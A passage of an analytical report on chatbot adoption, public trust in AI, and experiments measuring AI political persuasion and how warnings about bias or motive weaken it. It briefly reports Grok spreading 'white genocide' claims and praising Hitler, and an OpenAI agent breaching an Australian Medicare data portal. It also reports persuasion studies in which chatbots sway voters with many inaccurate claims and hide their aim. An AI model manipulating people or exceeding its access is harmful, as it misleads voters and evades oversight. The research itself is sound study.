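Social media influenced politics while most people distrusted the news they found there. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, researchers working with Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. The researchers compared these users with a randomly chosen group who saw no reminder, and estimated that the reminder produced 340,000 extra votes, mostly because its effect spread from friend to friend. Wang's list of persuasion rates includes a later study that puts Twitter's rate at 8.6% in favour of the Democrats in the 2016 presidential election.

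By 2026, social media and video networks had overtaken news organisations' own websites and apps as a source of news. In a Reuters Institute (2026) survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories, on average 54% used social and video networks for news, 52% used television and 51% used news sites and apps (The Online Citizen, *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low*, 2026). But only 22% trusted the news they saw on social media, while 37% trusted news in general (GIJN, *‘Unsettled Time’*, 2026).

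The gap has several possible explanations. People often come across news on these networks while looking for something else, and platforms decide how much of it they see. Meta, which owns Facebook, said in 2025 that it would show users more news, so part of the growth came from the company's decision. People may also distrust "news on social media" in general while trusting the accounts they follow, much as the patients O'Neill described doubted hospital consultants but still wanted their operations.

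Many of those accounts belong to individuals. The Online Citizen reports that 27% of people get some news from creators who specialise in it, and for 13% these creators meet most or all of their news needs. Audiences find creators easier to understand and more relatable than established outlets, but less trustworthy and impartial. They mostly use creators to supplement other sources, and only 3% rely on creators alone.

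The most successful individuals often bring credibility from elsewhere. Coughlin was a Catholic priest. Ronald Reagan was a film actor before he presented a television show in the 1950s, and exposure to that show still raised his vote in the 1980 presidential election, with a persuasion rate of 11.8% in Wang's list. Bari Weiss had been an editor at the New York Times before she founded The Free Press, an online publication that CBS later bought for an estimated $150 million. A new source could borrow such credibility by persuading such people to repeat its claims.

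### What the successes leave out

All seven cases in the table are successes, so they make new sources seem to gain influence faster than they usually do. Al Jazeera America, a cable news channel with a rich owner and experienced journalists, opened in 2013 and closed in 2016 because too few people watched. Researchers would have little reason to study its effect on a presidential election. Suppose that ten channels start, one changes votes after four years and the other nine close. A researcher who studies only the survivor will conclude that a new channel takes four years to gain influence, although it will most likely never gain any.

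But the table may also overstate how long influence took. Its last column shows when researchers had enough data to detect an effect, and they may have missed earlier effects. Even for Fox News, DellaVigna and Kaplan found no effect in an earlier draft of their paper.

Much of the older media's delay also came from practical obstacles unrelated to trust. In 1927 only 31% of Germans lived where they could receive a high-quality radio signal, and the monthly fee equalled two hours of a skilled worker's pay. Television could spread only as factories made sets, and Fox News only as cable companies made room for it. A source that reaches people through devices and services they already use avoids most of these delays. The Nazis' five weeks on radio are a closer comparison for such a source than television's twenty years, though the Nazis also had a government's power to silence their rivals.

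None of the voting studies measured how much listeners trusted the station at the time, so they cannot show how long trust took to form. Most of the vote changes they found were small. Coughlin had one of the highest persuasion rates in Wang's list, but Roosevelt still won 46 of the 48 states in 1936.

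## How fast chatbots were adopted, and how far they are trusted

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Less than four years later, about half of adults in six countries were using ChatGPT or a similar tool every week. The web took about nine years to reach half of Americans, and social media about seven. Researchers can only guess how much early listeners trusted radio, but pollsters have asked about chatbots almost from the start, so we can compare use with stated trust.

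### From release to half the population

By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Surveys can show what people use chatbots for, which these totals don't, and the Reuters Institute has run a similar survey three years in a row. The first two rounds covered Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States, according to *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). The third, covered in *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), added Australia, Finland and Norway. The table shows the share of adults in the original six countries who used generative AI, meaning chatbots and similar tools that produce text or images.

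| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used it in the past week | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Used it daily | 7% | 16% | 28% |
| Used it for information in the past week | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Used it for news in the past week | 3% | 6% | 9% |

Simon (2026) notes in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that chatbots have spread faster than smartphones or the internet did, at least in the United States. The latest survey round ran from 14 August to 28 September 2026, with about 2,000 respondents in each country, according to fg-zettelkasten's online research notes, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). They were not a random sample, so the institute treats differences of two points or less as meaningless.

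Comparing nine countries in 2026 with six in 2025 could be misleading. The institute bases its trends on the six countries it surveyed every year, so the 38% for information is probably also a six-country figure. The choice matters little in any case, because the averages for news are 9% across six countries and 8% across nine, and a difference that small could not explain a 14-point rise.

The share of weekly AI users who used it for news barely changed, from 17% in 2024 (3/18) to 18% in both 2025 (6/34) and 2026 (9/51), while the share who used it for information rose from 61% to 75%. More people get news from AI mainly because more people use AI. Experience may still change people's habits, since long-standing users could be turning to AI for news while newcomers who mostly want help with emails keep the average down.

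American surveys show AI use rising fast but differ on its level. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports that Pew found 24% of adults using chatbots daily in February 2026. In March, polling by the research group Epoch AI and Ipsos found that only 8% used AI at least six days a week. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* reports that this share reached 19% by August.

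Estimates of weekly use conflict too. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of adults had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the week before their May 2026 survey. But in February Pew found that only 49% had *ever* used a chatbot, and the Reuters Institute put weekly use in the United States at 49% in late summer. Pollsters recruit people differently and mention different products, and respondents may differ on whether an AI answer on Google counts. The change between two rounds of the same survey is therefore better evidence than any single figure. Pew's figure rose from 33% in 2024 to 49%, and Rainie and Anderson's rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65%.

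### News and elections

The Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report covers far more countries. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% of people worldwide, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news, so nearly everyone who gets news from a chatbot also gets it elsewhere.

Among people who use chatbots for news, 33% ask them how reliable a news source is, compared with 42% who ask follow-up questions and 35% who get the latest news. Checking sources this way is especially common in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Chatbots could therefore affect how far people believe a newspaper even if few people name chatbots as a source of news.

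A larger share of people may consult AI about elections than use chatbots for news in a given week. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of Americans by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, conducted before the November 2026 midterm elections. In the poll, 21% of adults said they had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue. This is about twice the weekly share for news, but it includes people who only planned to use AI, so the share who actually did so may be smaller.

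The two figures are compatible because the AP-NORC question covered a whole campaign and people can get political answers from a chatbot without looking for news. But learning about a candidate can mean looking up her age or asking whether to vote for her, so the 21% does not measure reliance on contested matters either.

### How far people trust what chatbots tell them

In the Digital News Report, 20% of people said they trusted news from AI chatbots. Among people who used chatbots the figure was 44%, and among those who didn't it was 17%. The overall figure is so low largely because non-users far outnumber users. With one person in ten using chatbots for news, the average is

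(0.10 × 44%) + (0.90 × 17%) ≈ 20%

Chatbots start not far behind search engines and social media in how much people trust them for news. According to GIJN, 32% of people trust the news they find through search engines and 22% trust the news they find on social media. The figure for chatbots is only slightly below the one for social media.

Users report much more trust when pollsters ask about the answers they have received. Simon reports that in the nine-country survey, 72% of those who had used AI for news trusted what it gave them, as did 75% of those who had used it for factual questions and 76% of those who had asked it for advice. One possible reason these figures are higher than the 44% is that "news from AI chatbots" makes people think about chatbots in general, including those other people use, while a question about answers they have received reminds them of particular ones that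 seemed fine.

Although 20% of people trust chatbot news, the other 80% do not all distrust it, because many have no firm opinion. Trust in particular products also depends on how well people know them. *How people use AI in 2026* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the institute's averages for nine countries. On average, 37% of people trust ChatGPT, which about a third use every week. Google's Gemini is trusted by 27%, Microsoft's Copilot by 18% and Anthropic's Claude by 13%. For all four, more people express trust than distrust. Claude's score is probably low because few people have an opinion of it.

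Americans give an even wider range of answers. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that in a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, 35% of adults said their household used AI to find information and only 14% trusted that information. Differences in question wording probably explain most of the gap between that figure and the 50% that NORC found five months later.

Low trust in AI companies has not kept people from using their products. In a CNN poll reported by ABC News, 69% of Americans said they trusted AI companies a little or not at all to do what was best for users. The share of Americans who use AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% in 2024 to 29% in 2026, according to KFF, a health research organisation. Of these users, 56% were confident they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true. Their confidence may be misplaced, as it often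 was among the students Jones and colleagues tested on hard questions.

### Does use build trust, or does trust lead to use?

The gap between 44% and 17% has two obvious explanations. Doubtful people might come to trust chatbots after trying them and finding the answers good, or people who already trusted chatbots might have been more likely to start using them. The first would be better for a new source's influence, because getting people to try it would be enough to earn their trust. If the second were the full explanation, the source would soon run out of people willing to try it.

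A single survey can't show whether trust leads people to use chatbots or use leads people to trust them. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who don't use chatbots for news in January, 200 trust them. By the next January, 100 of the group have started using them, and 44 of those new users trust them. If trust didn't affect who started, about 20 of the new users trusted chatbots beforehand and the other 24 came to trust them later. If use didn't affect trust, all 44 trusted chatbots before they started. In both cases, a survey in the second January would show that 44% of the new users trust chatbots.

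Panel data, from repeated interviews with the same people, would show which had happened, because researchers would know what each new user had thought in the first January. They would also need to check whether trust had risen among people who never started using chatbots, in case everyone's views had shifted, and to keep interviewing people who stopped. If a third of those who try chatbots are disappointed and stop using them, the remaining users will be more trusting on average than the original group, even though nobody's trust has risen.

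A panel would still leave some doubt about whether using a chatbot causes people to trust it. Someone who takes a job where everybody uses chatbots may start both using and trusting one because of her colleagues. An experiment could address this by paying a random half of a group of non-users to get their news from a chatbot for several months, much as Guess and colleagues paid people to see more of Fox News or HuffPost.

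National trends are little help in judging whether using a chatbot for news makes people trust it, because even a strong effect would barely change them. If starting to use one for news raised a person's chance of trusting it by the full 27 points, the rise in such use from 7% to 10% of people would have lifted overall trust by only about 0.8 points (3% × 27), too little for most surveys to detect.

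The Reuters Institute leans towards thinking that trust leads to use. In countries where people trust chatbots more for news, they also use them more for it, and this relationship is considerably stronger for chatbots than for social media. The institute's explanation is that people come across news on social media while doing something else, but have to decide to ask a chatbot. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if use built trust.

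The reasons people give for using AI suggest that trust plays a limited role in its adoption. In the nine-country survey, 64% said they used AI because it gave faster and easier answers, and 56% because they could talk to it in ordinary language. Only 21% said it was more reliable than other sources. Perhaps people need only a minimum level of trust before they will use a chatbot. Someone who thinks chatbots invent the news won't ask one about it, but among people who trust them enough, speed may determine who uses one every day.

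Both processes are probably at work. The experiments on reliance suggest that a good record can raise trust in an AI whose advice people already follow readily. More than half of those who use chatbots for news don't say they trust that news, so stated trust is not a strict requirement for using them.

### Countries and age groups

Use of chatbots for news is growing most in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and in southern and eastern Europe, where people already get much of their news through platforms. The trade publication Press Gazette reports weekly use for news of 14% in South Korea and 12% in Greece, and no growth in Britain or the United States. The nine-country survey later in the year found growth in every country, though less in Britain and France than in Japan, so the pause may have been short.

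Attitudes to AI in general follow a similar geographic pattern. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which optimism outweighed concern overall, but people in Western countries were much more worried. Even so, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons used AI every week despite their doubts about privacy and trust.

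Age differences are larger. In the 2025 survey of six countries, 59% of people aged 18 to 24 used generative AI weekly, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over. The Digital News Report found that 17% of the youngest group and 5% of the oldest used it for news.

Young people are the heaviest users of AI, but also the most pessimistic about it. McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, found that they were the most likely to expect it to harm society and to harm them personally. Among Americans under 30, 48% expected a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. A graduate who uses a chatbot to write job applications, for example, may also fear that AI will replace workers in those jobs.

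Young people's trust in ChatGPT itself has also fallen. Among 18–24s in six countries, net trust (the share who trust it minus the share who distrust it) dropped by 13 points between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, though they still trusted it more than people over 45 did. The 18–24s were the most experienced group, so experience does not always build trust. One explanation is that heavy users see more mistakes. According to fg-zettelkasten's notes, people who know more about AI's limitations use and trust it slightly less, once researchers control for awareness of AI.

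Use of chatbots for news varies with interest in politics as well as age. Among people who describe themselves as very left-wing, 16% use chatbots for news, as do 15% of those who describe themselves as very right-wing and 18% of the most intensive news consumers. These people tend to have settled opinions, so the current audience for chatbot news may be harder to sway than the general public. It may also be more likely to vote.

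### AI answers that people did not ask for

A growing number of people receive AI answers without choosing to use AI. Google and other search engines now place an AI-written paragraph above some results. In the nine-country survey, 57% of people had seen or used such answers in the past week, a larger share than had opened a chatbot. AI features had also reached 49% of people on a news site or app, a quarter on their phones or computers, and 21% on social media or messaging apps. Only 20% thought they had seen none, and some of them may have seen one without noticing.

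At work, employers often decide whether to adopt a chatbot. Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel, so office workers may get it because their company bought a licence. Alexander reports that 10% of people pay for AI themselves and 9% have paid access through work or school.

People can adopt AI this way without deciding whether to trust a new source. Someone who types "how long does a passport renewal take" into Google has decided, at most, to trust Google, and she reads the AI paragraph because it comes first. She may extend some of her trust in Google to it, or she may discount it as soon as she sees the label "AI". We can't learn which from general questions about trust in chatbots, because they don't measure what she does with the paragraph.

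Whether people click through to the original source is a better clue. Across 27 countries, 4% of people told the Reuters Institute they always or often clicked through from AI chatbots to the underlying news story, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. The gap exaggerates how rarely chatbot users click through, because these are shares of everyone surveyed and only 9% of people in those countries used chatbots for news. Roughly four in nine of those users say they click through regularly. They were also more likely than users of search or social media to click to verify the news or find out about its source.

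People may overstate how often they check information, since most of us like to think we do. Pew avoided this problem in 2025 by recording the browsing of about 900 American adults. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a source inside the summary on 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. Summaries may not explain that whole difference, because Google doesn't assign them at random, and simple questions may both attract summaries and need fewer clicks. Even so, 1% is very low, given that readers have to open a source to check the summary against it.

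Google sent a third fewer visitors to publishers worldwide in the year to November 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, and news executives expect a further 43% fall over three years. The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* (2026) puts the fall in the United States at 38%. People have also been moving from websites to video and social media, so AI summaries may not be the only cause.

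Someone who reads an AI summary and clicks no links has either accepted it without checking or did not care enough to check, in which case they may forget it immediately. Accepting the summary without checking fits the definition of trust used here, even if the reader has never formed an opinion about whether AI deserves trust.

### Have errors and scandals slowed adoption?

Total chatbot use kept growing through every chatbot scandal of 2025 and 2026 for which later survey figures exist. The effects on particular products are harder to judge, and there are no before-and-after figures for the most recent incidents.

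In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. In July Grok praised Hitler, and the company apologised. In the 2026 survey, slightly more people distrusted Grok than trusted it. Alexander notes that trust rose modestly across other chatbots but not for Grok.

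The scandals may not have caused this, although it looks like a penalty for them. DeepSeek, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI had not praised Hitler, yet they also had more distrusters than trusters. People may dislike Grok because of its owner's politics, or because users made it produce sexualised pictures of real women around the start of 2026. The figures do suggest that the damage was limited to Grok. If its behaviour had convinced people that chatbots in general were unreliable, trust in its rivals should have fallen too.

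The "QuitGPT" campaign of early 2026 called on people to abandon ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's political and military ties. Weekly use of ChatGPT still rose from 22% to 34% between the institute's surveys before and after the campaign. The campaign may have slowed that growth, but nobody knows how much use would have risen without it. The 13-point fall in net trust among 18–24s would be consistent with a protest spreading among the young. However, the survey included no question about their reasons, and a year of getting wrong answers to homework questions could also explain the fall.

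In the autumn of 2026 AI companies disclosed a series of incidents involving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Information Age reported that in one incident an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September. The institute finished its interviews on 28 September, before most of the disclosures, so its figures do not measure the public's reaction to them.

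The reaction may well be small. In that survey, 67% of people had not used an agent in the past week and only 14% had used one for a real task, so most people have no agent to give up. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may see no connection between that and a breached government portal. Officials deciding whether to let agents into their own systems have more reason to see one.

Errors about voting might matter more, because they affect ordinary users directly. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on questions such as how and where to vote. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because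 part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

If errors were independent, a voter who asked three such questions of a chatbot with the average error rate would have a 36% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.86³). No survey has yet compared trust or use before and after NPR's story. Most voters will not have read it, and those who got a wrong answer may never find out, or only when they arrive at a closed polling station. People have little reason to question these answers, which concern routine facts like the polling station address on the Harbour Institute's leaflet.

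## How much distrust weakens persuasion by AI

Low trust in chatbots limits their political influence only if it makes people harder to persuade. Researchers have tested this by giving some people a reason to doubt an AI just before they talk to it. Telling people that they were talking to an AI made no measurable difference to how much it persuaded them, but telling them that it was biased against their party, or that it might be trying to change their minds, reduced its persuasive effect by a quarter to a half.

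### Persuasion without a warning

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in a set of experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of human persuader moved people's agreement with a policy, and how many more the AI moved it.

| Human persuader | Effect | AI's lead |
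|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was between 12.8 and 13.9 points, depending on which studies the researchers combined.

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at each point in their old conversations. They improved by about a point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI's average.

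The AI also raised more money than human canvassers did. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive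 effect.

Those claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. A typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, so a sceptic would have to assess one every 23 seconds.

The explanation has some weaknesses. Shorter, slower messages also made people feel less understood, so the limit changed more than the number of claims. And asking a model for more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Instructing the models to argue with information reduced the persuasive effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13, but made little difference to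 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models were still more persuasive than campaign adverts.

### Policies, candidates and obscure questions

AI can persuade people on a wide range of policies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion on 707 issues with 76,977 British adults. Conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Instructing models to use facts and evidence increased their average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but often made them less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

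Presidential candidates are a harder test, because most voters already have an opinion of them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argued for one of two candidates. They then compared the two groups on a scale from 0 (strong support for one candidate) to 100 (strong support for the other).

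| Vote | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | 2.9 points |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 10.0 points |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | 9.9 points |
| Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelics, people without extreme views | 22.7 points |

These figures are the gaps between the effects of two AIs persuading people in opposite directions, so they are not directly comparable with the 13.9 points above. If both AIs in Canada were equally persuasive, each moved people about five points.

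The American gap was small even though Lin and colleagues had given participants a reason to trust the AI by telling them it was neutral and non-judgemental. They revealed its real instructions only afterwards. (Nature Asia's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), says instead that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.) When the choice is as familiar as Trump against Harris, people probably resist persuasion more because their opinions are settled than because they distrust the source.

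When the researchers told the AI not to use facts or evidence, the gap fell by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. No form of distrust described below reduced persuasion by as much.

### How quickly the effect fades

Most of the effect disappears within months even if nobody warns people. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

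More of the effect remains after only one month. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third remained for the American election, although a direct comparison of the two groups at one month was too imprecise to confirm this.

Together, the studies suggest that the effect fades more slowly over time. If it shrank by 60% every month, about 1% would remain after five months (0.4⁵), but the later survey found about 14% after five to ten months. This comparison is rough because the models and issues differed, but it suggests that a conversation can leave a small lasting change after most of its effect has gone.

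The fading of persuasive effects protects voters less if a campaign times its conversations for the week before the vote, or if a chatbot that people use every day keeps returning to the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

### Telling people that it is an AI

Labeling a message as AI-written is the simplest way to prompt distrust, but the best experiments find that it has almost no effect on persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some saw no author. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, with a difference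 of 0.1 points between the AI label and no label. The message did one point worse with the AI label than with the human one, which could be chance, though older people responded less well to the AI label.

The word "expert" may have offset some of the doubt that "AI" created. But a plainer label also failed to reduce persuasion in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Agreement rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it.

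The label probably failed to reduce persuasion because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Among those who saw no label, at least 98% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, and three in ten falsely remembered seeing a label. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI. The requirement may be worthwhile for other reasons, but these results suggest it will hardly reduce persuasion.

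Some earlier studies seem to disagree. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. In another, people rated an AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. The likeliest explanation is that asking people how persuasive an argument is differs from measuring whether it changed their minds. They may rate an AI lower and still be persuaded by it, much as the students in an earlier experiment followed an assistant whose advice they said they were unlikely to take.

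### Telling people that it is biased against their party

An accusation of partisan bias weakens persuasion more. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other side of politics. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party, so Democrats, for example, saw him with Donald Trump. ChatGPT then argued against the belief over three rounds of conversation with each participant.

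Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when people received no message about bias, and by 0.86 points when they received the strongest one. That message reduced persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. It also lowered the share of people who gave up the belief entirely from 34% to 22%.

The true reduction may be somewhat larger. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured change from before the conversation to after it, without a control group that discussed a neutral topic. They also selected people who held a particular belief, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time anyway. If 0.20 points of the fall would have happened without any persuasion, the AI's real effect was 1.00 points without the message and 0.66 with it, a reduction of 34%.

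People who read the strongest message wrote more and argued back more in the conversation. This fits the view that distrust makes people examine a message more critically better than the view that it makes them stop listening. The protection may therefore depend on what people know. Someone who is vaguely suspicious of a chatbot arguing against rent control, but has never heard a good argument for it, has little to say in reply.

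The AI argued for the view most economists hold, so distrust here left people further from expert opinion. They also became slightly less trusting of chatbots in general, less willing to let an AI challenge their views again, and less supportive of politicians who use AI to gather information on policy.

Accusations of bias are already common. Trump, for instance, has repeatedly called AI "woke". But this kind of distrust weakens persuasion only among people who think the AI favors the other side. If half of an audience believed the accusation and reacted as these participants did, and the other half ignored it, the average effect would fall by 14%. If one party adopted a chatbot, the chatbot's supporters might even come to trust it more.

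### Telling people that it wants to persuade them

Warnings about motive reduced persuasion the most. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with an AI, some participants read a short paragraph saying that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The AI then argued about housing policy in the first experiment and about one of 15 political questions in the second.

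The warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%, but did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general. In the second experiment, some people were also told which way the AI would argue, but this protected them no better than the general warning did. A persuader is unlikely to announce its goal, but a school or newspaper could give the general warning without knowing which way a particular chatbot would argue.

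The 48% figure is an average of percentages, and it may not apply equally to strong and weak persuasion. People without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, and warnings removed an average of 2.1 points, which is only about a quarter of that. This is only a rough check because the two averages weight topics differently, but it leaves open the possibility that warnings remove a smaller share of the effect when the AI is more persuasive.

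The other evidence counts against that possibility. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Agreement rose by 6.3 points in this group, half the rise among people who saw no label. Since the chatbot in that experiment was nearly as persuasive as the one that beat the debaters, a warning can apparently halve a large effect too.

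All three groups in that experiment had heard that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, but this was evidently not enough to put them fully on their guard. Those who saw the instructions argued back more, rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. An actor who gets caught may therefore face more public support for punishment, as well as being less persuasive.

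### People who already distrust AI

Ordinary distrust builds up over years, so reading an experimenter's paragraph may not reproduce it well. Another approach is to ask people how much they trust AI and test whether those with more trust are easier to persuade. Lin and colleagues found that they were in Canada, where general trust in AI was the most important of 19 characteristics, including age, education and ideology, for predicting how much the conversation persuaded someone. In Poland, age was the most important, and older people were harder to persuade.

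This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who trust AI differ from people who don't in other ways. Suppose that open-minded people move 12 points in any conversation and stubborn people move 4, whatever they think of AI. Suppose also that 70% of those who trust AI are open-minded, compared with 30% of those who distrust it. The average movement is then

trusting: (0.7 × 12) + (0.3 × 4) = 9.6 points

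distrusting: (0.3 × 12) + (0.7 × 4) = 6.4 points

In this example, trust has no effect on persuasion, even though it appears to add 3.2 points, so a scandal that destroyed everyone's trust in AI would leave them just as easy to persuade.

Lin and colleagues also did this analysis after seeing the data, which makes it more likely that a pattern arose by chance. The warning experiments avoid the first problem because they assigned the warning at random, but they tested doubt that was only a few minutes old. The Canadian result is useful mainly because it points in the same direction and concerns distrust that people already had before the study.

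### A warned AI against an unwarned canvasser

We can combine these results to get a rough idea of how persuasive an AI would be if its audience distrusted it. In their first two studies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect was 13.9 points. If a warning cut it by 48%, what remained would be

13.9 × (1 − 0.48) ≈ 7.2 points

That is close to the 6.9 points professional canvassers achieved with people who had received no warning. The next table applies each reduction to the same 13.9 points.

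| What people learn beforehand | Reduction | Effect left | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it is an AI | None detected | 13.9 | – |
| That it is biased against their party | 28% | 10.0 | 8.3–11.7 |
| That AI models can be told to persuade | 48% | 7.2 | 5.6–8.8 |
| Its actual instructions | About 50% | 7.0 | – |

The figures come from different studies and populations. The AI's 13.9-point effect is for British policies and is relative to a group that had a neutral conversation. The 28% and 48% reductions come from Americans, with other issues and models, and are based on the change between two answers by the same person. The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in each reduction. The canvassers took part in a third study, in which the AI's effect was about 12.8 points. A 48% cut to that effect would leave 6.7 points, slightly less than the canvassers' effect, while the same cut to 13.9 points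 leaves slightly more, so the result is best treated as a tie.

The comparison also favors the canvassers, because a warning might weaken their effect too. If it cut their effect by the same 48%, to 3.6 points, the AI would again be about twice as persuasive. But people who open the door to a canvasser usually know what the visitor wants, so they might learn little from a warning.

A distrusted AI would therefore be about as persuasive as a trained professional whom nobody had warned people about, and it could hold far more conversations at once. The kind of distrust tested so far would greatly reduce the AI's advantage over human campaigners but would not make it harmless.

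### What the experiments leave out

All these studies paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a 14-minute political conversation is hard to reproduce when people aren't paid. Many would never start one or would leave after the first message, so the experiments probably overstate how much an AI can persuade the people it contacts, on average.

The experiments may overstate the effect of warnings because people read the warning moments before the conversation, in a survey designed to make them notice it. In the British experiment, 98% of people who saw only the AI label could recall it afterwards. A warning heard at school or on the news months earlier would be easier to forget. In politics, warnings also come from people with their own motives, and a voter who hears a senator attack a chatbot may distrust the senator rather than the chatbot.

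However, distrust may also stop people from talking to a chatbot at all. These experiments could not detect that effect, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to exchange at least two rounds of messages. If a warning halves the effect of each conversation and also halves the number of people who agree to have one, it removes three-quarters of the total effect.

The persuaders were also unfamiliar to the people they talked to. A warning about AI in general may do little to weaken persuasion by a familiar assistant that has been right about everything the user has checked.

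Participants also heard from only one persuader. In an election, the other side replies, and a voter can ask a second chatbot what is wrong with the first one's argument. Such rebuttals could reduce the effect much more than a warning, because they would supply counter-arguments that a suspicious person may lack. The second chatbot would help less if it were much less capable than the first, or if the same actor controlled both.

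### Would repeated warnings fade or accumulate?

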